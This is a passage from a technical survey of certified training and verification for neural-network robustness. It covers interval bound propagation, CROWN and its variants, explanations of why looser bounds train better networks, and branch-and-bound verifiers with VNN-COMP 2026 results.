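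At ε = 1/255, which allows each colour value to change by at most one level, the verified error was 93.87%. This figure comes from the IBP bound alone, because an exact solver would have been too slow for this network. The network classified 16% of the images correctly and provably kept the right answer for 6%. A classifier that always gives the same answer can't be changed by any perturbation, but it is right for only 0.1% of the images, so the network's certificates do reflect information in the photographs. The results were still far from useful. Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that they pale beside the accuracy of ordinary networks, and presented them as a demonstration that IBP could scale.

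### The cost in accuracy

Training for each of these certificates lowered standard accuracy, and the loss was largest on the harder datasets. This table compares ordinary, adversarial and IBP training in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. Each cell gives the standard error, then the error under PGD.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary | Adversarial | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% / 99.63% | 0.70% / 3.73% | 1.66% / 6.12% |
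| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66% / 87.24% | 15.54% / 42.01% | 29.84% / 45.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% / 100% | 20.33% / 75.95% | 50.51% / 65.23% |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 48.84% / 100% | 51.52% / 70.03% | 84.04% / 90.88% |

IBP lowered standard accuracy by one percentage point on MNIST and by 34 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified half of the unperturbed test images. Its certified accuracy was 32.04%, so its predictions were provably robust for about two thirds of the images it classified correctly.

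The adversarially trained networks had much lower standard error than the IBP networks, and usually lower error under attack. But Gowal and colleagues could not prove an error bound below the trivial 100% for any of them in the time available. On MNIST at 0.3, the adversarially trained network withstood PGD on 96.3% of the images but had no guarantee, while the IBP network withstood it on 93.9% and was provably robust on 92.0%.

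The IBP network had the lower PGD error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but this apparent exception is misleading because the adversarially trained networks in this experiment performed unusually badly. Gowal and colleagues note in a footnote that the best known network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method had an error of 52.96% under 20 steps of PGD without restarts. Their large IBP network had an error of 60.1% under the same attack.

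Gowal and colleagues also found that the filters in the first layer of their IBP networks were mostly close to zero, as Wong and colleagues had found for theirs. Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's effective capacity, and that larger networks are therefore often preferable. Larger networks also start with wider intervals, which is the main reason ε has to increase so gradually. The following year, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) likewise attributed instability in IBP training to very loose bounds early in training. For deeper and wider networks, Gowal and colleagues had proposed using a tighter but slower relaxation together with IBP at the start of training.

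## 2019 to 2025: why looser bounds train better networks

By the end of 2018, interval bound propagation (IBP) had two known weaknesses. Its very wide intervals made early training unstable, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 it did worse than Wong and colleagues' tighter relaxation. Adding a tighter bound to the training loss helped with both. Yet in all but one setting, the most successful recipe returned to pure IBP before training ended, and networks trained only on tight bounds usually had lower certified accuracy than IBP networks. Researchers spent the following years trying to explain why.

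### CROWN: working backwards from the margin

In the second of the two networks worked by hand in the previous section, the margin is h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0, although the true minimum is 0.2. CROWN, a bound that Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from the margin and substitutes backwards. Both units are active everywhere in the ball, so each equals its input:

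h₁ − h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

CROWN inserts the worst pixel values only at this point. Since x₂ is at least 0.1, the margin is at least 0.2, and this bound is exact.

Like Wong and Kolter's bound, CROWN replaces an unstable ReLU with an upper or a lower straight line. Both methods use the same upper line. Wong and Kolter gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, but CROWN gives it slope 1 if the unit's interval extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the two lines.

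This choice often gives a better bound, but not always. In the one-input toy network from the explanation of exact solvers, the second unit's input runs from −2 to 1. CROWN therefore uses a slope of 0 and gets a margin bound of −0.5, while Wong and Kolter's slope of 1/3 gives 0.17.

Like Wong and Kolter's method, CROWN has to bound every hidden unit before it can bound the output, using the same procedure for each. With L layers of n units, this takes roughly L × n times as long as an ordinary pass through the network, which is too slow for training large networks.

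### CROWN-IBP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, used the backward calculation only for the final margins. In their method, CROWN-IBP, a forward pass of IBP computes the intervals for the hidden units, and CROWN then works back from the margins to the pixels. The backward part takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass per class, or ten passes for CIFAR-10.

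The training loss uses a mixture of two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound

Both bounds are valid, so any mixture of them is valid too. In the example, with β = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues started with β = 1 and lowered it to 0 as ε rose to its full value, so training ended on IBP alone, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they kept β at 1 throughout.

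They compared the two methods on Gowal and colleagues' large architecture, with three ways of weighting the loss on unperturbed images. The table gives each method's result with the lowest verified error. Each cell shows the standard error, then the verified error.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% / 2.75% | 1.17% / 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.12% / 8.47% | 1.82% / 7.02% |
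| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74% / 14.80% | 2.17% / 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.22% / 55.19% | 28.48% / 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.43% / 70.81% | 54.02% / 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.97% / 78.12% | 66.06% / 76.80% |

The gain was largest at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where CROWN-IBP matched the 46.11% verified error of Wong and colleagues. At 8/255, the best published IBP result was Gowal and colleagues' 68.44%, verified with the IBP bound alone. Zhang and colleagues, citing direct communication with that team, report that reaching 68.44% required an extra adversarial training loss, and that the error without it was 73.52%. Interval bounds alone therefore do not account for the improvement between the two versions of Gowal and colleagues' paper.

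CROWN-IBP also trained more reliably than IBP. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on 18 small and medium architectures for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10, raising ε at different speeds. When ε rose quickly and the loss on unperturbed images had zero weight, IBP failed to converge on some of the networks.

Zhang and colleagues also examined why the older linear relaxations did badly at large ε. As they raised ε to 0.3 on a small MNIST network, Wong and colleagues' method stopped one layer's weights from growing, and from about ε = 0.2 the weights shrank while the verified error climbed. Under CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that training on linear relaxations regularises a network too strongly, forcing it to be simpler than the task requires.

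They also computed the verified error of a 4-layer MNIST network trained with IBP, using three different bounds at ε = 0.3. IBP gave 10.68%, CROWN 65.26%, and Wong and Kolter's bound 97.77%. A linear bound can be looser than IBP because a sloping line through the origin allows an unstable unit's output to be negative, which IBP rules out. CROWN is tighter than IBP on most networks, but no theorem guarantees it.

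### Faster training in 2020 and 2021

CROWN-IBP's backward pass takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, such as the 200 in TinyImageNet. In 2020, Xu and colleagues reduced this computation with loss fusion, which bounds the training loss directly instead of first bounding the margin over every other class.

A year later, Shi and colleagues shortened the period of rising ε, which had taken hundreds of passes through the data. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, they did this by adding batch normalisation (rescaling each unit's values by their mean and spread over the current batch), a regulariser and special initial weights. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) followed Shi and colleagues' schedule in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, training on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes, with ε rising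 during the first 80. Gowal and colleagues had trained their best CIFAR-10 network for 3,200 passes.

The initial weights keep the intervals at about the same width from layer to layer. In the earlier example of a layer with 500 inputs, weights of about 0.05 multiplied the radius by 25. If the ReLUs then halve the intervals on average, the radius stays constant when the average absolute weight is 2/500 = 0.004.

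### The paradox of certified training

CROWN-IBP mixes two bounds, so its success does not show how well a tight bound works alone. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained each network with a single relaxation and certified it with the same one. They measured each relaxation's tightness by using it to certify a normally trained MNIST network at many radii, then taking the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

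Their comparison also includes two other relaxations, DeepZ and hBox. DeepZ gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method. hBox treats linear layers exactly, as CROWN does, but encloses each unstable ReLU in a plain interval. "CROWN-IBP" here means training on the CROWN-IBP bound throughout, without the shift to IBP. The last two columns give certified accuracy for small convolutional networks.

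| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP was the loosest relaxation, but it gave the best networks in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture that Jovanović and colleagues tested. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP scored 41.1% and IBP scored 40.4%.

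Of the methods in the table, hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it can certify anything IBP can. The best possible network for IBP would therefore score at least as well under hBox. If hBox training still produces a worse network, gradient descent must be failing to find good weights that exist. This argument does not extend to CROWN or DeepZ, since neither is provably tighter than IBP.

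### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties of the loss that could mislead gradient descent, one of which is discontinuity. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For any w from −1 to 1, the lowest output is 1, which IBP computes exactly. CROWN also gives 1 if w is slightly negative, because its rule sets the slope to 0. If w is slightly positive, the rule sets the slope to 1, and the bound becomes (−1 + w) + 1 = w. At w = 0.01 the bound is only 0.01, and the gradient there does not reflect the fact that lowering w by 0.02 would raise the bound to 1.

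hBox has jumps at a different place, where a unit becomes stable. Take two identical units, both ReLU(x + w), and subtract one from the other. The true difference is always 0. While the units are unstable, hBox gives each its own interval, and its lower bound on the difference falls towards −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both units are always active, hBox cancels them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps.

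To analyze the other property, sensitivity, Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by δ and worked out how complicated the final bound could become as a function of δ. Under IBP, the bound is piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by slopes of the form u/(u − ℓ), where u and ℓ depend on the weights, so each layer produces ratios of higher-degree polynomials. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree can reach 2 × 3 × 100² = 60,000. This is an upper limit, and a real network may stay far below it, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

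The table compares only five relaxations, which differ in several ways at once, so Jovanović and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied continuity more directly. They loosened IBP by widening each interval by an amount ω before every ReLU. In a second version, the widening jumped between 0 and ω as the weights changed. This version is never looser than the first, so it would be expected to train better networks if only tightness mattered.

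| Loosened IBP on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady widening | 82.0% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| Few jumps | 83.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 times as many jumps | 81.9% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

The tighter bound did produce slightly better networks when there were few jumps, but when jumps were very frequent, training collapsed to the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer. This is good evidence that discontinuity can ruin training, although the jumps were artificial. Sensitivity was not tested as directly.

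Removing the faults from existing relaxations proved difficult. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 eliminates the jump at w = 0 but creates new jumps where a unit becomes inactive. Removing those too makes the bound much looser. Jovanović and colleagues tried a systematic set of such modifications, and none beat IBP.

### Propagation tightness

A difficult loss explains why tight relaxations disappoint, but not why a bound as loose as IBP works at all. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied how training changes the weights so that the intervals fit. They define propagation tightness as

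τ = width of the exact output interval / width of the IBP interval

A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its intervals are far too wide. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact widths come from |W₂W₁| and the IBP widths from |W₂||W₁|. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so terms with opposite signs cannot cancel as they do in W₂W₁.

Both ReLUs in the hand-worked network are active, so it behaves like a linear network. The exact margin, 2x₂, has a radius of 2ε, while IBP gives 4ε, so τ is 0.5. The pixel x₁ reaches the margin along two paths, with weight +1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂. These contributions cancel in the exact margin, but IBP adds their magnitudes. Both paths from x₂ have weight +1, so IBP loses no precision there.

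For a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input and each output, no two paths between them have weights of opposite sign. Networks with only non-negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some others.

The condition is very restrictive. If no weight is zero, any two outputs must respond in the same direction to every pixel or in opposite directions to every pixel. In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix are free. Setting weights to zero gets around this, which may be one reason why Gowal and colleagues found so many filters close to zero in their IBP networks.

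### Width, depth and ε

Random initial weights are far from meeting the condition. For a two-layer linear network with a hidden width of d and Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues show that the expected tightness is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 units. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. In a six-layer network of that width, it is at most 0.056³, so the intervals are on average more than 5,000 times too wide. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because it changes the exact and the IBP widths by the same factor. Shi and colleagues' initialisation therefore prevents the intervals from exploding without making them more accurate.

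IBP training raises tightness. Mao and colleagues proved this for linear networks under an assumption about how the exact and IBP widths respond to changes in the weights. The 2024 version required the exact widths to respond at most half as strongly as the IBP widths, in relative terms. A later revision, with proofs checked in Lean, replaces this with a condition that becomes stricter as the network's outputs become more sensitive to its inputs. The theorem therefore covers fewer cases than it first seemed to, but the experiments don't depend on it.

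For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measured tightness for very small boxes around each image. On a small MNIST network, their measurement agreed with an exact solver's to within 0.5% for radii up to the training radius. The table shows their results for a 4-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT, a 2020 method, uses no interval bounds, and its accuracies come from earlier publications. SABR, a later method, propagates intervals for only a small part of the ball.

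| ε and training | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| 2/255, COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| 2/255, SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| 2/255, IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| 8/255, adversarial | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| 8/255, COLT | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| 8/255, SABR | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| 8/255, IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

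At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, COLT's certified accuracy was more than 9 points higher than IBP's, even though COLT's intervals were on average over 100 times too wide, so high tightness did not bring high certified accuracy. A complete verifier can evidently handle such a network when the radius is small. At 8/255 the order reversed, and the two methods with tightness above 0.9 had the highest certified accuracy.

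As IBP networks got deeper, the share of CIFAR-10 training images that IBP could certify at 2/255 peaked at 7 layers and then declined. Adding width kept helping, with diminishing returns. Mao and colleagues explain this with a calculation about narrow layers. Suppose that images with many pixels vary in only 100 independent directions. A linear layer of width 100 can compress them and the next layer can restore them perfectly, but together the two layers enlarge the radius of an IBP box about 64 times, and the radius of the tightest possible box about 8 times. A wide layer can avoid this enlargement by passing the pixels through unchanged.

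In practice, the benefit was small. Doubling the width of a standard 7-layer network raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255. Mao and colleagues write that width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but in their table IBP's falls slightly at 8/255, from 34.17% to 33.98%.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sharp curves in the loss are what holds tight relaxations back, smoothing them out should let the tight relaxations win. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing. They replaced the loss at the current weights θ by its average over randomly perturbed weights:

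L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

Averaging the loss over noise removes its jumps, and the smoothed loss provably has derivatives of every order if the original does not grow too fast. The noise must be strong enough to flatten the bad local minima but not so strong that it flattens the good ones too.

This average can't be computed exactly for a network, but two methods approximate it. PGPE, an older algorithm, evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite perturbations, θ + e and θ − e, and moves the weights towards whichever side has the lower loss. It needs no gradients but many samples. With 256 samples per step, training a network of about 5,000 weights on MNIST took 304 GPU-hours. The other method, randomised gradient smoothing, averages the gradients at two perturbed points and is up to 40 times faster. It can miss jumps in the loss because the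 gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere, so the average of the sampled gradients is also zero.

The table gives certified accuracies for a 3-layer network trained with and without PGPE. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the differences do not depend on the choice of relaxation for certification.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | IBP, smoothed | CROWN | CROWN, smoothed |
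|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

In all four settings, IBP beat CROWN without smoothing but lost to it with smoothing. At the two smaller radii, smoothed CROWN also beat unsmoothed IBP, as Jovanović and colleagues' explanation predicts. The reversal on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is much less impressive, since smoothing made both methods worse there and CROWN came out ahead only because IBP lost more. The PGPE runs may also have put IBP at a disadvantage, because they started from adversarially trained networks, on which IBP's intervals are extremely wide.

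The faster approximation let Balauca and colleagues train 5-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.36% for IBP, 53.16% for CROWN without smoothing, and 54.91% for CROWN with smoothing, so CROWN had most of its advantage over IBP even without smoothing. Together with Wong and colleagues' earlier success at 2/255 and Zhang and colleagues' decision to keep the CROWN-IBP bound there, this suggests that the paradox arises mainly at large radii, and only in some networks at small ones.

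At large radii, CROWN still did worse than IBP, even with smoothing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 5-layer network reached 25.25% with smoothed CROWN and 29.12% with IBP. Starting from the finished IBP network and continuing with smoothed CROWN gave 29.25%, 0.13 points more than IBP alone. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a network needs stronger regularisation than CROWN provides to be verifiable at this radius. This fits Mao and colleagues' measurements, in which only the networks with very high tightness did well at 8/255.

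The two explanations seem to apply in different ranges. Jumps and sensitivity explain much of the trouble with tight bounds in small networks at small radii. At large radii, IBP's regularizing effect on the weights appears to be useful in itself, even though it lowers accuracy. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes, and they could not train the 7-layer networks that achieve the best published results because CROWN was too slow. In 2026, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, still described the leading methods as combinations of adversarial training with IBP bounds.

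### What interval analysis can express

All these results concern the networks that training finds. Separate theoretical work covers which networks exist, and in particular whether IBP's looseness limits certified accuracy no matter how good the training is.

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network for which IBP gives the function's true range on every box to within δ. If a classifier's worst-case margin on an image is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, some network approximates the classifier so that IBP proves a margin of at least 0.3.

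The theorem is possible because the same function can have many networks, and IBP treats them differently. One of Baader and colleagues' examples is a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ways to write it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives the first network a range from −1 to 2. It gives the second its exact range, 0 to 1, because the outer ReLU cuts off everything below zero. The proof uses such cut-offs throughout. It divides the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each one from small bumps clipped to a fixed height, so IBP's error in a slice can never exceed the slice's thickness.

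In 2022, Zi Wang and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions with a more efficient construction. They also gave first results on how hard it is to construct such networks. In the same year, Yihan Wang and colleagues proved that IBP training converges to a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough.

Other theorems seem to point the opposite way. Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in 2022 that for some simple functions, such as the absolute value |x|, no ReLU network makes IBP exact on every box. For the obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), IBP gives a range of 0 to 2 when x lies between −1 and 1, although the true range is 0 to 1.

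Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied which functions tighter relaxations can bound exactly. Among piecewise-linear functions of one variable, IBP can exactly bound those that only rise or only fall. CROWN-style bounds and the triangle relaxation can also exactly bound the convex ones, such as |x|. Relaxations that treat several units of a layer together can exactly bound all piecewise-linear functions of one variable.

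With two or more inputs, no relaxation that treats units one at a time gives exact bounds on all input boxes, even for max(x, y), the larger of two numbers. A network can compute this function as y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to reach (x − y + 1)/2, so the total can reach (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Baader and colleagues prove that rewriting the network cannot make the triangle relaxation exact on all boxes.

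*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends this to relaxations that consider whole layers at once. Even these cannot be exact for every ReLU network, but any function made of linear pieces can be computed by some network on which such a relaxation is exact. Relaxations that treat units separately do not offer this guarantee.

The positive theorem is consistent with the negative ones because it guarantees an error as small as desired, and they rule out only an error of exactly zero. For max(x, y), no network makes the triangle relaxation exact everywhere, but some network brings even IBP's error below 0.01. A certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, so a small enough error does not prevent certification.

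The positive theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but it does not limit the network's size or show how to train it. Baader and colleagues' construction places its bumps on a grid over the input space. With just three grid values per pixel, the grid for an MNIST image would have about 10^374 points.

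## 2020 to 2026: branch-and-bound verifiers

An image counts as certified only if a verifier proves that the network is robust on it, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. On Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255, an exact solver gave a certified accuracy almost 6 percentage points higher than the IBP bound did.

Since about 2020, the strongest verifiers have used branch and bound. They compute a quick lower bound on the margin and, if it isn't positive, divide the problem into cases and bound each one. Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding also search over cases, but they rely on linear programs. The newer verifiers use CROWN-style bounds, which need little more than matrix multiplication.

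### One split by hand

Lowering the constant in the one-input toy network from 1.5 to 1.2 makes a split necessary. The margin is now

g(x) = 1.2 − max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, x − 1)

for x between −1 and 2. Its true minimum is 0.2, at x = 1, so the prediction is robust. But the triangle relaxation gives 1.2 − 4/3, or about −0.13, which proves nothing.

The verifier picks an unstable ReLU, here the first unit, and considers its two states separately:

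- Inactive: x lies between −1 and 0. Both units output 0, so the margin is 1.2.
- Active: x lies between 0 and 2, and the first unit outputs x. The second unit is still unstable, but its output is never below the line (x − 1)/2. The margin is therefore at least 1.2 − x + (x − 1) = 0.2.

Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof. If the bound for either case had stayed negative, the verifier would have split the second unit within that case. The verifier stops when it has proved every case, when it finds a real input with a negative margin, or when time runs out. With a constant of 0.9, for example, the bound for the active case would be −0.1, and running the network at x = 1 would confirm that this input is a counterexample.

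Like the earlier exact solvers, this search is complete, but each split can double the number of cases, so the choice of which unit to split matters. Splitting the second unit first would not improve the bound here unless the verifier also recomputed the first unit's interval. Both cases would include x = 1, where the first unit's old triangle still allows an output of 4/3, so both bounds would stay at −0.13.

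### α-CROWN: adjustable slopes

The proof of the active case depended on a line with slope 1/2. CROWN's fixed rule allows only slopes of 0 or 1, and either gives a bound of −0.8. α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, can adjust the slope α of each unstable unit's lower line between 0 and 1. Every value in that range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can raise the bound with gradient ascent and stop at any time. It also adjusts the slopes it uses to bound the hidden units, because narrower intervals there make the later triangles smaller.

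### β-CROWN: bounds that respect the splits

In the toy network, the condition x ≥ 0 shortened the input range. In a deep network, a split fixes the sign of a weighted sum of earlier units, which usually does not give a range for any single pixel. CROWN's backward calculation cannot include such a condition. A linear-program solver can handle it but is slow.

In *Beta-CROWN* (2021), Shiqi Wang and colleagues handled splits with less computation by giving each one a multiplier β ≥ 0. If the split makes a unit with input z active, so that z ≥ 0, they subtract βz from the margin. If it makes the unit inactive, they add βz. Neither change can raise the margin for inputs that satisfy the split, so the minimum of the new expression is a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0.

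Take the case where both toy units are active. The margin is then x − 0.8, and the second unit's state requires x − 1 ≥ 0. Ignoring that condition, the lowest value for x between −1 and 2 is −1.8, at x = −1, where neither unit would really be active. Subtracting β(x − 1) with β = 1 gives

(x − 0.8) − (x − 1) = 0.2

which is the true minimum. The verifier adjusts α and β together. Since its bounds are valid throughout, a user can stop it early and treat it as a strong incomplete verifier.

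### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that holds for every real input but excludes some impossible points from the relaxation. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two toy units. The triangles allow y₁ = 4/3 together with y₂ = 0, but in the real network y₁ never exceeds y₂ by more than 1. Adding the constraint y₁ ≤ 1 + y₂ gives

1.2 − y₁ + 2y₂ ≥ 0.2 + y₂ ≥ 0.2

and so proves robustness without any split. Because the constraint links two units, it is not subject to the barrier that Salman and colleagues found for relaxations that treat units separately.

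GCP-CROWN (2022) adds general cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS (2024) infers such planes from the branch-and-bound search. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these methods. For smaller networks, it can also pass α-CROWN's intervals to a mixed-integer solver.

### Graphics processors and network size

Bound propagation uses the same operations as training, so it runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). The cases in a branch-and-bound search are also independent, so a GPU can bound many of them in one batch.

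The ACAS Xu aircraft networks show how much faster verification has become. In 2017, Reluplex needed hours or days to check some of their safety properties. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 queries in a standard set within the limit of 116 seconds per query, many of them in about two seconds. Better algorithms and newer hardware both contributed to the speedup.

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, 15 of them in under 30 seconds and the other three in about 18 minutes each. The properties cover changes to as little as a single pixel and as much as all 150,528 input values. A change to a few pixels can leave most units stable, so the number of parameters doesn't reliably predict difficulty. Two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each were much harder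 for the same verifier.

### VNN-COMP 2026: rules and ranking

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Researchers propose benchmarks, and participants vote on which to include in the regular track. That track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost.

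A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and an undecided instance earns nothing. Guessing "robust" therefore pays only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which makes the maximum total 2,400. These are the top five tools:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
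| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92.1%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79.4%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78.2%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59.0%) | 0 |

The wrong answers include claimed counterexamples that the organisers could not confirm. If NeuralSAT had left those 94 instances undecided, it would have scored about 1,866 and moved up one place to third. The three tools that ran on machines without GPUs finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

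Vibecheck, new in 2026, came within 3% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines known techniques, including slopes adjusted as in α-CROWN, with its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs.

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give it 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

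### Benchmarks from applications

Many of the 2026 benchmarks come from engineering problems. Besides ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN solved every instance for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts (62 instances), classify malware (150), estimate quantities for databases and video streaming (194), and control a simulated quadrotor drone (80). It also solved 68 of 69 instances for electric power grids and 66 of 72 for a simplified object detector.

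A verifier can solve an instance by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. One benchmark uses small sentence classifiers meant to recognise medical queries or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, 662 of them by finding counterexamples. For traffic-sign networks with weights of only +1 or −1, it found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

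### Benchmarks for image classifiers

The image benchmarks use networks closer to those in the rest of the literature on certified training. The table gives the share of instances solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | 60 | – | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
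| TinyImageNet | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| VGG16 | 18 | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |

These shares are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team chose the images and removed those that plain CROWN could verify. The CIFAR-100 networks are residual networks with up to 19 convolutional layers, trained using CROWN bounds. This training may favour CROWN-based verifiers, much as Raghunathan and colleagues' networks were easiest to certify with the bound used in training.

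The rise on CIFAR-100 probably reflects some real progress, but the instances can change from year to year. The VGG16 set, for example, contained one counterexample in 2025 and none in 2026. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include benchmarks designed to track progress across years.

Konstantin Kaulen built the certified-training benchmark from six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines attacks with interval bounds. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. For a wide network at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified 60.28% of the images and left 14.33% undecided. Kaulen then chose ten images per network, including three that α,β-CROWN had left undecided. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 instances robust and found 11 counterexamples.

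Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gives a rough idea of what the search adds. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples with PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. On the certified-training benchmark, it found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but no proofs. On CIFAR-100, both tools found 33 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved no properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. On the malware networks, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was hardly necessary there. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may explain some of the difference on the larger networks.

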